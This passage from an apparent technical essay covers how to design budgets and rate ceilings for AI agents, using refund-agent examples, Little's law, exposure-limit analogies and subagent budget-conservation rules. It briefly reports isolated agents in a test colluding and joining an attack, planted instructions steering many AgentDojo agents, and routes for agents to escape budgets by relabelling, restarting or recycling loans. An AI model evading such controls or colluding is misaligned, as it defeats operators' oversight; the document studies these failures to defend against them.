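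Persistence depends on how long people take to notice a mistake and undo it, and on how much of it they can't undo. The table gives plausible values for the refund company, assuming its customer database keeps deleted records in a recycle bin for 30 days. An operator should replace them with figures from its own incidents.

| Wrong action | Time to notice | Time to undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
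| A $50 refund that wasn't due | Up to 30 days, if the company checks its accounts monthly | Weeks, if the customer agrees to repay | The $50, if the customer keeps it |
| An email with the wrong delivery date | Hours, until a customer complains | Minutes, to send a correction | Whatever customers did in the meantime |
| A deleted customer record | Until an employee looks for it | Minutes, within the 30 days | The whole loss, after 30 days |
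| A leaked password | Until somebody spots the misuse | Minutes, to change it | Whatever the thief copied |
| A leaked customer file | Possibly never | Impossible | The whole disclosure |

For refunds, the time it takes to notice a mistake matters most. The company seldom recovers the money from a bad refund, but finding it lets the company correct the faulty instruction before the agent pays out more.

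A deletion is easy to undo for 30 days and permanent afterwards, so the company has to look for wrong deletions before the recycle bin empties. A check every two weeks leaves at least 16 days to restore a record. An agent with permission to empty the bin can make any deletion permanent immediately.

An operator can arrange in advance for some harms to end on their own. If a password expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, even if nobody notices the leak. The thief could still copy a customer database in that time.

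### How much harm is outstanding

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the average number of items in a system to how fast they arrive and how long they stay. If 60 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, the shop holds ten customers on average. The same relation holds for mistakes that nobody has found yet:

harm outstanding = rate of harm × persistence time

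Suppose the agent pays out $1,000 in refunds a day, 2% of it wrongly, and the company finds each bad refund after 30 days. The company then has an average of $20 × 30 = $600 in undiscovered losses. If a faulty instruction makes every refund wrong, those losses grow to $1,000 × 30 = $30,000. With a rolling 24-hour ceiling of $1,000, they can't exceed that amount, because all the undiscovered refunds fall within the last 30 days. If the ceiling resets at midnight instead, the maximum is $31,000, since 30 days can overlap 31 calendar days.

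To hold undiscovered losses to $10,000, the company could lower the ceiling to about $333 a day. It could also keep the $1,000 ceiling and check its accounts often enough to find every error within ten days, which takes employees' time but delays no customers. Or it could cap unreviewed refunds at a total of $10,000 and free up budget as employees review them, as described in the previous section. By Little's law, employees would then have to review refunds within ten days on average for the agent to keep paying $1,000 a day.

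An average persistence time can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 90% of bad refunds come to light after one day and 10% after 300 days, for an average of about 31 days. If the agent pays out $1,000 a day in bad refunds, the quickly found ones account for $900 of the undiscovered loss and the slow ones for $30,000. Finding the quick ones twice as fast would cut that loss by $450, while finding the slow ones twice as fast would cut it by $15,000.

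### Eleven days in a loop

The $47,000 bill from two agents that kept asking each other for clarification resulted mainly from slow detection. Ye and Tan, citing a November 2025 TechStartups article, write that the team discovered the loop when the invoice arrived. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account by the company involved, GetOnStack, which had built four agents to research market data. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and its account is also a sales pitch.

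The weekly costs in the account don't add up to $47,000. The agents cost $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 over four successive weeks, a total of $25,658. Even if the eleven days all fell in the last two weeks, the loop cost at most $24,640 on these figures. The $47,000 may include costs that the summary leaves out.

Whatever the exact loss, it equaled the spending rate times the delay, and a ceiling would have limited the rate. The agents cost about $18 a day in the first week. A ceiling of five times that, $90 a day, would have limited eleven days of looping to $990 even if nobody had looked. It would probably have shortened the delay too. Spending averaged $127 a day in the second week, so the agents would have had requests refused, and somebody might have asked why. But a loop that kept each day's total under $90 could still have run until the invoice arrived.

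### From persistence time to window

Let *C* be the ceiling, *W* the length of a rolling window and *D* the time each harm persists. If *D* is no longer than *W*, every harm still outstanding happened within the last window, so the total outstanding is at most *C*. If *D* is longer, the total can reach *C* times the number of windows needed to cover *D*. For refunds with *C* = $1,000, *W* = 1 day and *D* = 30 days, the total can reach $30,000.

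If the harm is permanent, a repeating window does not limit the total. An agent that may send five customer files a day to outside companies can send 1,825 in a year and 9,125 in five years. Limiting the total requires a lifetime ceiling, which counts every file the agent has ever sent.

A window much longer than the persistence time causes the opposite problem, because harm that is already over still uses up the budget. Suppose a maintenance agent restarts servers, each of which is down for ten minutes. A ceiling of three restarts in 24 hours would block the fourth even if the first three servers had been running again for hours. Kubernetes avoids this by limiting how many copies of an application are down at once. An operator who can measure outstanding harm directly doesn't need a window.

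The effects of the support agent's actions last for very different lengths of time, so the company needs several windows at once, like the three that California applies to licence points.

| Action | How long a mistake lasts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a routine email | About a day | 300 in 24 hours |
| Paying a refund | 30 days until discovery | $10,000 in 30 days |
| Deleting a record | 14 days, if employees check every two weeks | 20 in 14 days |
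| Sending a customer file to another company | Forever | 50 in total |

The company should also keep the $1,000 daily ceiling on refunds, because the 30-day ceiling alone would let a faulty script pay out $10,000 within minutes.

### Limits on what workers breathe

Regulators of workplace air also chose windows based on what each substance does to the body. In *EH40 workplace exposure limits*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains that some effects come from the total a worker inhales over time, while others follow a brief exposure. It therefore limits the average concentration over eight hours and, for some substances, also the average over any 15 minutes. To get the eight-hour figure, an employer multiplies each concentration by the hours a worker spent in it, adds the results and divides by eight. A 12-hour shift at 4 milligrams per cubic metre counts as 4 × 12 ÷ 8 = 6 milligrams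 per cubic metre.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *The biological basis for exposure assessment* explains that the right averaging time depends on how quickly the body clears a substance. Under steady exposure, the amount in the body rises until the substance is removed as fast as it comes in. If the body clears half of it every *h* hours (its half-life), the amount after *t* hours is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of that final level. With a half-life of 2.5 hours, the amount reaches 89% of the final level in an eight-hour shift, so exposures within one shift determine the dose. With a half-life of ten days, it reaches only 2.3% in one shift, and the substance builds up over weeks of work. Inspectors therefore take short samples for irritants and estimate long-term exposure for asbestos.

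The final level also follows Little's law, so it equals the rate of intake times the average time the substance stays in the body, which is about 3.6 hours for a half-life of 2.5 hours. For an agent, the company's employees clear mistakes by finding and undoing them.

The ILO Encyclopaedia calls the split into short samples and eight-hour averages an "extremely crude" translation of the biology. An operator's few windows will be crude too. If an operator has windows of one day and 30 days, and the harm from a mistake lasts ten days, the 30-day window is safer because harm can't accumulate past its limit.

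Short windows can also limit peaks. Peaks matter when the body clears a substance quickly and the damage rises faster than the exposure, according to the encyclopaedia's account of research by Rappaport. An agent can cause similar damage. If it asks 300 customers over a month to confirm their addresses, employees can easily handle the resulting questions, but if it asks them all within ten minutes, the calls may jam the phone line.

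HSE warns that frequent bursts of exposure lasting less than 15 minutes can cause harm even when they satisfy both the eight-hour and short-term average limits. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, guidance from an American association of workplace health specialists, partly addresses this by restricting exposures between the two limits to less than 15 minutes each, at most four times a day, with at least an hour in between. For some fast-acting substances, ACGIH also sets a concentration that workers' exposure should never exceed, much as the company never lets its agent refund more than $50 at once.

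People who live where they work get no break to recover. For submarines and saturation diving, in which divers live under pressure for long periods, HSE divides the eight-hour limit by five. A full week has only 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so this lowers the limit slightly more than the extra hours justify. The refund company has a similar problem if it runs its agent at weekends. A mistake on Friday at 18:00 lasts until an employee arrives on Monday at 9:00, 63 hours later, and a ceiling of $1,000 per 24 hours allows $3,000 in bad refunds by then. A separate ceiling of $1,000 for the whole weekend would reduce that to the weekday level.

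### Radiation doses

Harm from radiation may never go away. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer, so it started from a lifetime total. According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, the commission judged that a worker could tolerate about 1,000 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) over a working life, or 20 mSv a year for 50 years.

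A strict annual limit of 20 mSv would have ruled out an occasional job with a higher dose. The commission therefore averages the 20 mSv over five-year periods, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. A worker can receive up to 50 mSv in a single year but no more than 100 mSv in five years.

The five-year periods are fixed windows, so a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, a total of 200 mSv in four years. This bunching makes little difference to a risk that depends on the lifetime total, because ten periods still add up to at most 1,000 mSv.

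The company could set its ceiling on shared customer files in the same order, starting with the total. If it can accept sharing 50 files over the agent's five years of service, that averages ten a year, and a second ceiling of 25 in any one year would leave room for a busy period.

An older American scheme from 1975, which OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reprints, set a lifetime ceiling of 5 rems (50 mSv) for every year of age above 18, so a 30-year-old could have accumulated up to 60 rems. Someone who started at 18 and kept to the planned limit of 5 rems a year could never exceed the ceiling. But the scheme also had a looser annual limit of 10 to 15 rems for doses assessed afterwards, and the lifetime ceiling stopped workers from receiving that much year after year.

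### Alerts on error budgets

Engineers who run large online services use several windows to decide when to wake somebody up. A service might promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, the number of failures it can have without breaking the promise. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook for such engineers, recommends these starting values:

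| Share of the 30-day budget used | Within | Budget gone, at that rate, after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 50 hours | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 5 days | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 30 days | Open a ticket for a working day |

Google describes two problems with alerting on a single window. An alert that fires only when a service uses 5% of its budget in an hour never fires at a slightly lower rate, even though that rate uses up the whole budget in 20.5 hours. An alert on the average over 36 hours fires within about two minutes of a complete outage, but it keeps firing for 36 hours after the fault is fixed. Google recommends adding a second window one-twelfth as long as the main one and alerting only when the rate of budget use exceeds the threshold in both. With a one-hour main window and a five-minute short window, the alert stops five minutes after the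 errors do.

Google chose these windows based on how soon somebody has to react, not how long the harm lasts. The refund company should base the windows for its ceilings on how long the harm lasts, and its alerts on how much time is left before it reaches a ceiling.

Google's percentages would not suit the refund agent. Two percent of a $10,000 budget is $200, so four valid refunds in an hour would page an employee. An error budget counts only failures, but the refund total also includes valid refunds. Google reports a similar problem with low-traffic services. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and would page an engineer immediately. The company could make the alerts more accurate by applying the percentages only to refunds that employees have found to be wrong, but the alerts would then be delayed until employees had checked the refunds.

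### When a long window blocks useful work

A long window can stop an agent for weeks after one busy morning. Suppose the only limit on a company's refund agent is $10,000 in 30 days. If the company recalls a faulty lamp and 200 customers ask on Monday morning for the $50 they are owed, the agent pays them all and then can't issue another refund for 30 days, although it has done nothing wrong.

The daily ceiling with the same worst case does no better for customers overall. At $333 a day, the agent would pay six of the 200 on Monday and at most 180 in 30 days. The 30-day ceiling permits any series of refunds that the daily ceiling permits, because $333 every 24 hours adds up to less than $10,000 over 30 days. The daily ceiling does give steadier service, because some capacity always comes back the next morning.

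Keeping the $1,000 daily ceiling alongside the 30-day one gives some of that steadiness. The agent would pay 20 customers on Monday, pass the other 180 to employees and be able to pay 20 more on Tuesday. If it spent the daily maximum, it would reach the 30-day ceiling in ten days.

Reviewing refunds shortens the wait further. If an employee needs a minute to check each refund, checking all 200 takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the agent could have its whole allowance back by Monday afternoon. Faster detection would also help. If the company found every bad refund within seven days instead of 30, it could apply the $10,000 ceiling to a seven-day window, which would raise the steady allowance from $333 to about $1,430 a day without raising the worst case.

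Google's short second window works for an alert, which has done its job once the errors stop, but not for a ceiling. If the company enforced the 30-day ceiling only while the last few hours were also busy, the agent could start paying again after a short pause, while $10,000 in refunds was still unchecked.

The objection is weakest for permanent harm. If an agent has sent 50 customer files to another company in one morning, the company running it should find out why before the agent sends a 51st.

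## Who the limit attaches to: session, user, agent or fleet

A ceiling of $1,000 a day means little until the company decides whose refunds count towards it. If the support agent runs as 20 sessions, each handling ten tickets under its own $1,000 ceiling, the ceilings never block a refund. The same happened with the ten copies of the agent that each had a ceiling. The table compares per-session ceilings with a ceiling on each customer account ($100 in 30 days) and one on the whole company ($1,000 in 24 hours).

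| Ceiling | Paid if a faulty policy refunds all 200 tickets | Paid to a customer who opens 40 tickets | Paid to someone who opens 40 accounts with one ticket each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per session | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $100 per customer account | $10,000 | $100 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 for the company | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Customer and company together | $1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

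### From one session to the whole company

A session ceiling stops a loop like the accounting agent's if it stays within one run. The running total is lost when the session ends, so a restart brings a fresh allowance. If a supervising program restarts a stopped agent every five minutes and the agent is still stuck, a ceiling of $1,000 per session allows $12,000 of spending an hour.

A task ceiling applies to the whole job, however many sessions it takes. People can get around it by splitting the job, as customers do when they open four support tickets about one lamp. The company could instead attach the ceiling to the order number, which all four tickets share.

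A per-user limit stops one person from taking everybody's share, but someone with a second account can get around it, and it doesn't cover scheduled jobs that no user started. Redpanda's agent budgets include the calls an agent makes for a user, but not calls the user sends straight to the gateway, so an employee whose agent has used up its budget could send the same requests from a script.

The effect of a per-agent ceiling depends on how the gateway identifies the agent. Redpanda identifies agents by name, so if someone deletes an agent and recreates it under the same name, its earlier spending in that period still counts. A copy under a new name gets its own budget. Redpanda also records a permanent ID for each agent it creates, but a budget tied to that ID would reset whenever someone recreated the agent.

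Cloudflare lets operators attach a label such as an agent ID to each request, and can give each distinct label its own budget. An agent that can write its own label can get a new budget with every call by changing the label. Cloudflare's login product avoids this for users by having the gateway add the authenticated user ID.

A limit on the bank account that pays refunds covers every agent that draws on it. The limit has to be attached to the account, because if it were attached to an access key, a replacement key would bring a new allowance. Agents can still give money away by other routes, such as gift cards. An organisation-wide limit covers those too if it includes every route, and it then misses only activity outside the gateway, such as payments by a department with its own payment provider.

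### Limits for the person on the receiving end

Limits on individual agents can still let a customer receive too many emails. If a company has separate agents for sales, support, deliveries, billing and surveys, and each may email a customer three times a week, the customer can get 15 emails a week although every agent obeys its limit. *MAGIQ*'s counters for each pair of agents have this weakness, because a new sender forms a new pair with its own counter.

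The company could instead limit each customer to five messages a week across all its agents. The agents then have to share one counter, which has to link a customer's different email addresses and phone numbers to the same person. This keeps customers from being pestered, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending one false announcement to each of 10,000 customers.

A shared counter also lets one agent use up the limit before another needs to send a message. If the sales agent sends five offers by Tuesday, the support agent can't send a safety recall on Wednesday. The company should exempt such notices or reserve one of the five messages for them.

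### Why cheap identities defeat the limit

If each identity may spend *C*, someone with *n* identities can spend *n* × *C*. In the example above, opening an account might take two minutes and bring in $50, so a person with enough spare email addresses could bring in $1,500 an hour.

Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines networks of computers with no common owner that guard against faulty members by relying on several at once. One faulty member can defeat this safeguard by posing as many. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities, or the participants have roughly equal resources and coordinate to an unrealistic degree.

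According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an authority is enough only if it makes sure that nobody gets two identities. Douceur gave no method for this, and in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

The refund company is the central authority for its own agents, so it can keep a register of them and forbid them to add entries. The Sybil problem there is mostly a matter of configuration. Duplicate customer accounts are harder to prevent, because the company wants anyone to be able to open an account. It can make extra accounts expensive by refunding only what an account has actually paid for, so the fraudster with 40 accounts would have to buy 40 lamps first.

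Good security practice can also weaken a budget tied to an agent's identity. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. If the identity changes every hour and each new one gets its own budget, a limit of $1,000 a day lets the agent spend up to $24,000 in a day. The budget should belong to something that outlasts the credential, such as the person or department the agent works for.

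### Where agent identity standards stand

Most of the technology needed to identify agents separately within one company already exists. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, points to OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for someone with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. It also reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. A gateway that receives only the employee's login can't distinguish the employee's refunds from the agent's, so it can't total them separately.

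Many organisations don't even have an internal register of their agents. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Standards for identifying agents across companies are unfinished. *AIP* cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, none of which authenticated their callers. The protocol's July 2026 version refined its authorization rules in six ways, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Standards for consumer agents are further behind. According to NIST, the FIDO Alliance's work on tying an agent's credentials to its user is still in an early phase. A shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that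 has the customer's password.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing several proposals. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) stresses that some are more mature than others and that discussion doesn't make them standards. In November, the IETF held a first session on tracing what agents do and for whom, but it has no working group on the subject yet.

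The most important open question for budgets is whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running instance of it. According to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), the November meetings also discussed how loosely OAuth has treated this distinction. The 20 refund sessions share one total if the identifier names the software, but if it names the instance, each session has its own total and starting a 21st adds another.

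*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF in May, would tie each identity to a physical security chip, so an attacker would need more hardware to get more identities. But a limit that follows one person's agents from shop to shop needs a way to link them, and Flanagan warns that such links could expose a medical condition or a secret job search. Limits on people are therefore safer when they rely only on one company's own records.

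### When one cause moves many agents

Suppose each of the 20 sessions has a 1% chance per day of going wrong and paying $50 on all ten of its tickets, a loss of $500. The expected loss is 20 × 1% × $500 = $100 a day. If the sessions fail independently, three or more will fail on the same day only about once in a thousand days, so the company would rarely lose more than $1,000 in a day.

The sessions run the same model with the same instructions, though. If a faulty policy update causes all the failures, the 20 sessions fail on the same day. The expected loss is still $100 a day, but it comes as a $10,000 loss on one day in a hundred. Studying a single session to choose a limit can't reveal this difference.

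Agents can also work together. In a July 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A shared account for the whole fleet

Mohammadi designed his irreversibility budget for fleets whose agents may all react to the same event. In his example, a company has fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, and it can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. A supplier then announces a price rise, and every agent reasonably decides to buy at once.

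The budget keeps a running account for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents on one job) and for the tenant, the organisation that owns them. Before an action takes effect, software outside the agents does the following:

1. It works out the type of action from the tool and the request, and ignores the agent's own description. If it can't tell, it assumes the most expensive type that fits.
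2. It charges a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery. In the simulation, it charges 52% of the purchase price, a loss that only one purchase in 20 exceeds. The average loss is 25%.
3. It adds the charge to the totals of the agent, the workflow and the tenant, and compares each result with that account's budget.
4. If any of the three would go over, it refuses the action. Otherwise it records the charge in all three accounts in one uninterruptible step, so two agents can't both claim the last of the budget.

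An authorized person can approve an action beyond the budget. The action then counts against a separate, audited allowance, and the ordinary budget does not change.

Mohammadi simulated this fleet 300 times. With only a cap on each order and a rate limit on each agent, losses exceeded the tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount. Without the shared budget, a fleet of ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but a fleet of 200 lost 9.7 times the tolerance and a fleet of 1,000 lost 48 times the tolerance.

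The figure of 48 results mostly from how Mohammadi set up the simulation. He kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the fleet grew twentyfold, though a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept larger losses. He also built in the stampede by making each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase during the price alert. The simulation still shows that per-agent limits can't enforce a limit on the fleet's total, even when every agent obeys its own.

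He also tried a circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received reports immediately, but at 2.2 times when reports arrived 50 time steps late, a delay equal to the alert's duration.

Under the shared budget, all the routine purchases before the alert went through, but only 14% of those in the rush did. Ordinary purchases afterwards had to wait for the budget to refill. A limited number of approved exceptions restored 93% of the later purchases and added $75,000 of exposure.

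The weak point is the amount charged for each action. A full budget of $250,000 in charges corresponds to about $481,000 of purchases, on which the company loses $120,000 at the average loss of 25%. But the event that sets off the purchases may also make them harder to reverse, for example if fifty cancellations reach the same supplier on the same day. If the loss rises to 75%, the company loses about $361,000 while still within budget. When Mohammadi simulated such a drop in recovery, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Having the software detect the event and raise the charges helped only if this happened almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance.

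### Do agents' irreversible actions coincide?

Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo, to check whether real agents act alike. He counted tool calls that pay, refund, delete, update, send or create as external effects, and these made up 22% of all tool calls.

One analysis of τ-bench treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet, using 165 tasks with at least three runs each. Runs of the same task caused the same external effects far more often than they would if each agent acted independently of the task. This is weak evidence of a stampede, because any competent agent will call the refund tool when a customer asks for a refund.

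AgentDojo is closer to the case that worries operators. Its runs have different user tasks, but agents in different runs can read the same malicious instruction, planted in a document or message. Among 35 planted instructions with at least 20 runs each, the same external effect appeared in 84% of runs on average, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. Some of that overlap may come from user tasks that already called for the same kind of action. The agents also ran separately, so the data show that one text can lead many agents to act the same way, but not how many would do so in the same hour.

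### One bad agent can use up everybody's allowance

A shared ceiling lets one session block the others. If a faulty session pays out $1,000 by 9:05, customers in the other 19 sessions wait until the next day. An attacker who can't steal more than the ceiling can still exhaust it to stop refunds for everyone.

Mohammadi measured this by running a rogue workflow beside an innocent one. When both drew on one account, the innocent workflow completed 48% of its work. When he capped each workflow at 60% of the tenant's budget, the innocent one completed 89%, and the tenant's total limit still held. In another test, he capped each agent at 5% of the budget, and an attacker who split a transfer among many agents moved $200,000 instead of $459,000.

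Operators therefore usually set limits at several levels. Cloudflare's gateway accepts up to 20 spending rules and blocks a request if any applicable rule's limit has been reached. An operator can combine a single total for everyone with a separate budget for each agent and each user. Redpanda's default budget gives every agent its own pool, so one agent that runs out doesn't affect the rest. But those pools don't cap the fleet's total spending, which can grow with the number of agents. With a limit of $25 a day each, 40 agents can spend $1,000 a day and 80 can spend $2,000.

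The inner limits can add up to more than the outer one. If the refund company gave each of its 20 sessions $50, they could never spend more than $1,000 in total, but a session with two valid claims would have to refuse one while others paid nothing. If it gave each session $200, one faulty session could take at most a fifth of the company's allowance, though five could take all of it. An agent that divides its allowance among subagents faces the same choice.

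| Holder | Ceiling | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Order | What the customer paid, up to $50 | Several tickets about one lamp |
| Customer account | $100 in 30 days | A customer who keeps claiming |
| Session | $200 | One faulty run that uses up the allowance |
| Company | $1,000 in 24 hours | A faulty policy in every session |

Someone with enough accounts and cheap orders could still use up the company's $1,000 in a morning. The company could reserve $300 of it for customers whose accounts are more than a year old, since those are hard to create quickly. New accounts could then take at most $700, and six long-standing customers could still get $50 each that day.

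## Budgets shared across a tree of subagents

Suppose hundreds of tickets come in about a faulty lamp, and the support agent starts five subagents to help. If the software copies the parent's settings to each subagent, each gets its own ceiling of $1,000, and the six agents can pay out $6,000 in 24 hours without any of them exceeding its ceiling. If each of the five starts five more, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents and can pay out $31,000. A third level would bring it to 156 agents and $156,000.

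Dollars, calls and tokens add up across agents, so the software has to divide the budget among subagents or count their combined use against it. Copying the full budget to each subagent is an easy mistake because copying works for most other settings. Every subagent can have the same $50 limit per ticket and the same list of permitted tools. They can also share a 17:00 deadline, since running more agents doesn't extend it.

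### Four designs compared

Suppose the five subagents find valid claims totaling $300, $250, $200, $100 and $50, all made up of $50 refunds. Together they come to $900, which fits under the $1,000 ceiling.

With copied ceilings, the subagents pay the whole $900, but if more claims came in, they could go on paying well past $1,000.

With carved-out shares, the parent gives each subagent part of its own ceiling and can no longer spend that part. If it keeps $100 and divides the rest equally, each subagent gets $180, enough for three refunds. The subagents pay $150, $150, $150, $100 and $50, or $600 in total. Employees have to handle the other $300 in claims, although $400 of the ceiling is still unspent.

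With one shared pool, the gateway adds every subagent's refunds to the parent's total. The subagents again pay all $900, but a faulty one could use up the $1,000 before the others have paid anything.

With loans, each subagent starts with $180 and returns what it hasn't spent when it ends. After the first round, the parent has its own $100 plus $300 in returned money, which covers the remaining $300 in claims. Customers wait longer, because the parent can't lend the money again until a subagent ends.

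| Design | Paid, of $900 in valid claims | Most the whole tree can pay | Most one faulty subagent can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ceilings | $900 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Carved-out shares | $600 | $1,000 | $180 |
| One shared pool | $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loans | $900 | $1,000 | $180 per loan |

*Concordat* carves each subagent's budget out of its parent's. A parent with a limit in some unit can't give a subagent an unlimited allowance in that unit. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could have given a subagent −$500 and kept $1,500 for itself. The developers fixed this in the next version.

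*FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents may see, keeps one count of facts for an agent and all its descendants. A fact that both parent and child request counts once. A subagent can have a lower ceiling than its parent, but the gateway compares that ceiling with the whole tree's total. If the subagent's ceiling is 200 facts and the tree has already seen 150, the subagent can add only 50. A person approves every subagent, so an agent can't enlarge the tree by itself.

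*AESP* combines shares with a common total. It reserves a subagent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts each of the subagent's payments from the parent. An implementation has to reduce the reservation by the amount of each payment, or a $180 share with a $50 payment would take $230 from the parent's budget.

When a parent agent lends part of its budget to a subagent, only the unspent money should return to the parent. Refunds the subagent issued have to stay in the parent's 24-hour total after the subagent ends. Otherwise, the support agent could lend a subagent $900, end it once it had paid everything out, and lend the same $900 to the next one.

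### The conservation rule

Shares, pools and loans all keep the tree within the parent's ceiling. For shares and loans, this requires a conservation rule, which every agent in the tree has to satisfy:

parent's own spending + sum of its children's shares ≤ parent's ceiling

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* that this is enough, working up from the bottom of the tree. An agent without children spends at most its share. An agent with children accounts for its own spending plus at most its children's shares, and the rule keeps that sum within its ceiling. Repeating this step up to the root shows that the whole tree stays within the root's ceiling. Their software checks the rule across the entire planned tree before it calls any model.

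When a budget is divided among subagents, the parent's own spending is easy to forget. In one worked example, the root has 30 rounds, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. Its researcher gets 15 rounds and 50 calls, its coder 5 rounds and 15 calls, and its tester 10 rounds and 35 calls. These shares use up all the root's rounds and calls, so if the root is itself an agent, it has none left to combine the results.

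The rule also makes deep trees impractical. If a subagent with $180 keeps $30 and divides the rest among five subagents of its own, each gets $30, which is too little for one full refund. Splitting $1,000 evenly among 31 agents gives each about $32.

Ye and Tan describe three ways to set the shares. A parent can divide its budget in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, divide it equally if it has no estimate, or let the subagents request amounts and cap the requests. They recommend keeping 10 to 15% in reserve for coordination and surprises. When a subagent finishes, its unspent share joins the reserve, and the parent can give it to subagents that need more. In the lamp example, with perfect estimates, the subagents would have received exactly $300, $250, $200, $100 and $50, and no transfers would have been needed.

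The parent can safely choose the shares itself as long as the gateway checks that their sum doesn't exceed the parent's budget. A bad split then wastes capacity but can't raise the total.

### How zero violations can include an overrun

Ye and Tan tested their version of the rule on a pipeline of three agents that research a topic, analyse the findings and write a report. Each run had 100,000 tokens to divide, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. They report no violations of the conservation rule across the 50 topics tested, but in one run an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

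Both statements are true because the zero refers to the shares when the parent hands them out. If one agent gets 40,000 tokens, the other two can get at most 60,000 between them, however many the first agent uses. The software can refuse an agent's next call, but it learns how many tokens the last response used only after the agent has used them. The zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the software rejects any set of shares that doesn't fit.

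If the other two agents had used their combined share of 60,000 tokens, the run would have reached 116,000. A 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000. The overrun also grows with the size of the tree, because each agent can exceed its share by one response. *Concordat* reduces the problem by capping the length of each response. Refunds don't have this problem, because the gateway knows the amount before it pays.

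The experiment gives weak evidence that shares improve the work. Language models graded the reports, and the standard deviation of the grades was 1.75 with shares and 9.07 without. Most of that gap comes from one run without limits that failed completely. Without that run, the grades varied only 1.4 times as much without shares as with them, and Ye and Tan put the probability of a real difference at 88.5%.

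### Ceilings in credentials and balances that run down

Some designs write the budget into a signed credential, as *AIP* does. Any gateway can check the signature without contacting the issuer, but the credential can only set a limit. It can't track how much of the budget has been used.

Each agent that delegates work under *AIP* adds a signed block to the credential, and the block's budget can't exceed the previous block's. In one example, a root budget of $5.00 falls to 50 cents for a research agent and 10 cents for that agent's helper. Nothing in the credentials stops the parent from starting 100 research agents with 50 cents each, a total of $50. All 600 attempted attacks in *AIP*'s tests were rejected, including attempts to delegate too many times, but none of the six attack types combined several valid credentials whose budgets together exceed the parent's ceiling.

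*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a balance. Its credential states the initial number of calls, and the gateway checks how many remain. When an agent passes authority to a subagent, the new credential must cover the same action and resource, expire no later and allow no more calls. Comparing each child with its parent is enough to limit the expiry time but not the total number of calls, because the children's calls add up. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a supervisor may make one payment. With this comparison alone, the supervisor could give each of five workers a credential for one payment, and the bank would make five payments. The gateway can prevent this by also deducting the workers' payments from the supervisor's balance.

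*L3M*, an Amazon system for running agents (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), keeps permissions and budgets in separate records that the agent can't edit. A parent can give a subagent only permissions it has itself, and it keeps the ones it gives. The budget is a number of model calls, some of which the parent can lend to a subagent. The software refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the subagent retires. For example, a parent with 100 calls that lends 30 to each of two subagents has 40 left for itself.

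A computer-checked proof guarantees that the loans plus the parent's remainder never exceed the parent's limit, but it covers only one round of lending. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that later loans and returns need a further argument. Double counting is most likely when loans are returned. For example, Zhu and Wang note that the conservation rule doesn't help if a parent reclaims a loan after a timeout and the slow subagent then spends it anyway.

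### Inheriting what the parent has already used

*Bounded Agents* sets six ceilings that cover more than money, including one on cumulative blast radius. Each ceiling can stay the same or fall as work passes down a chain of agents, but it can't rise.

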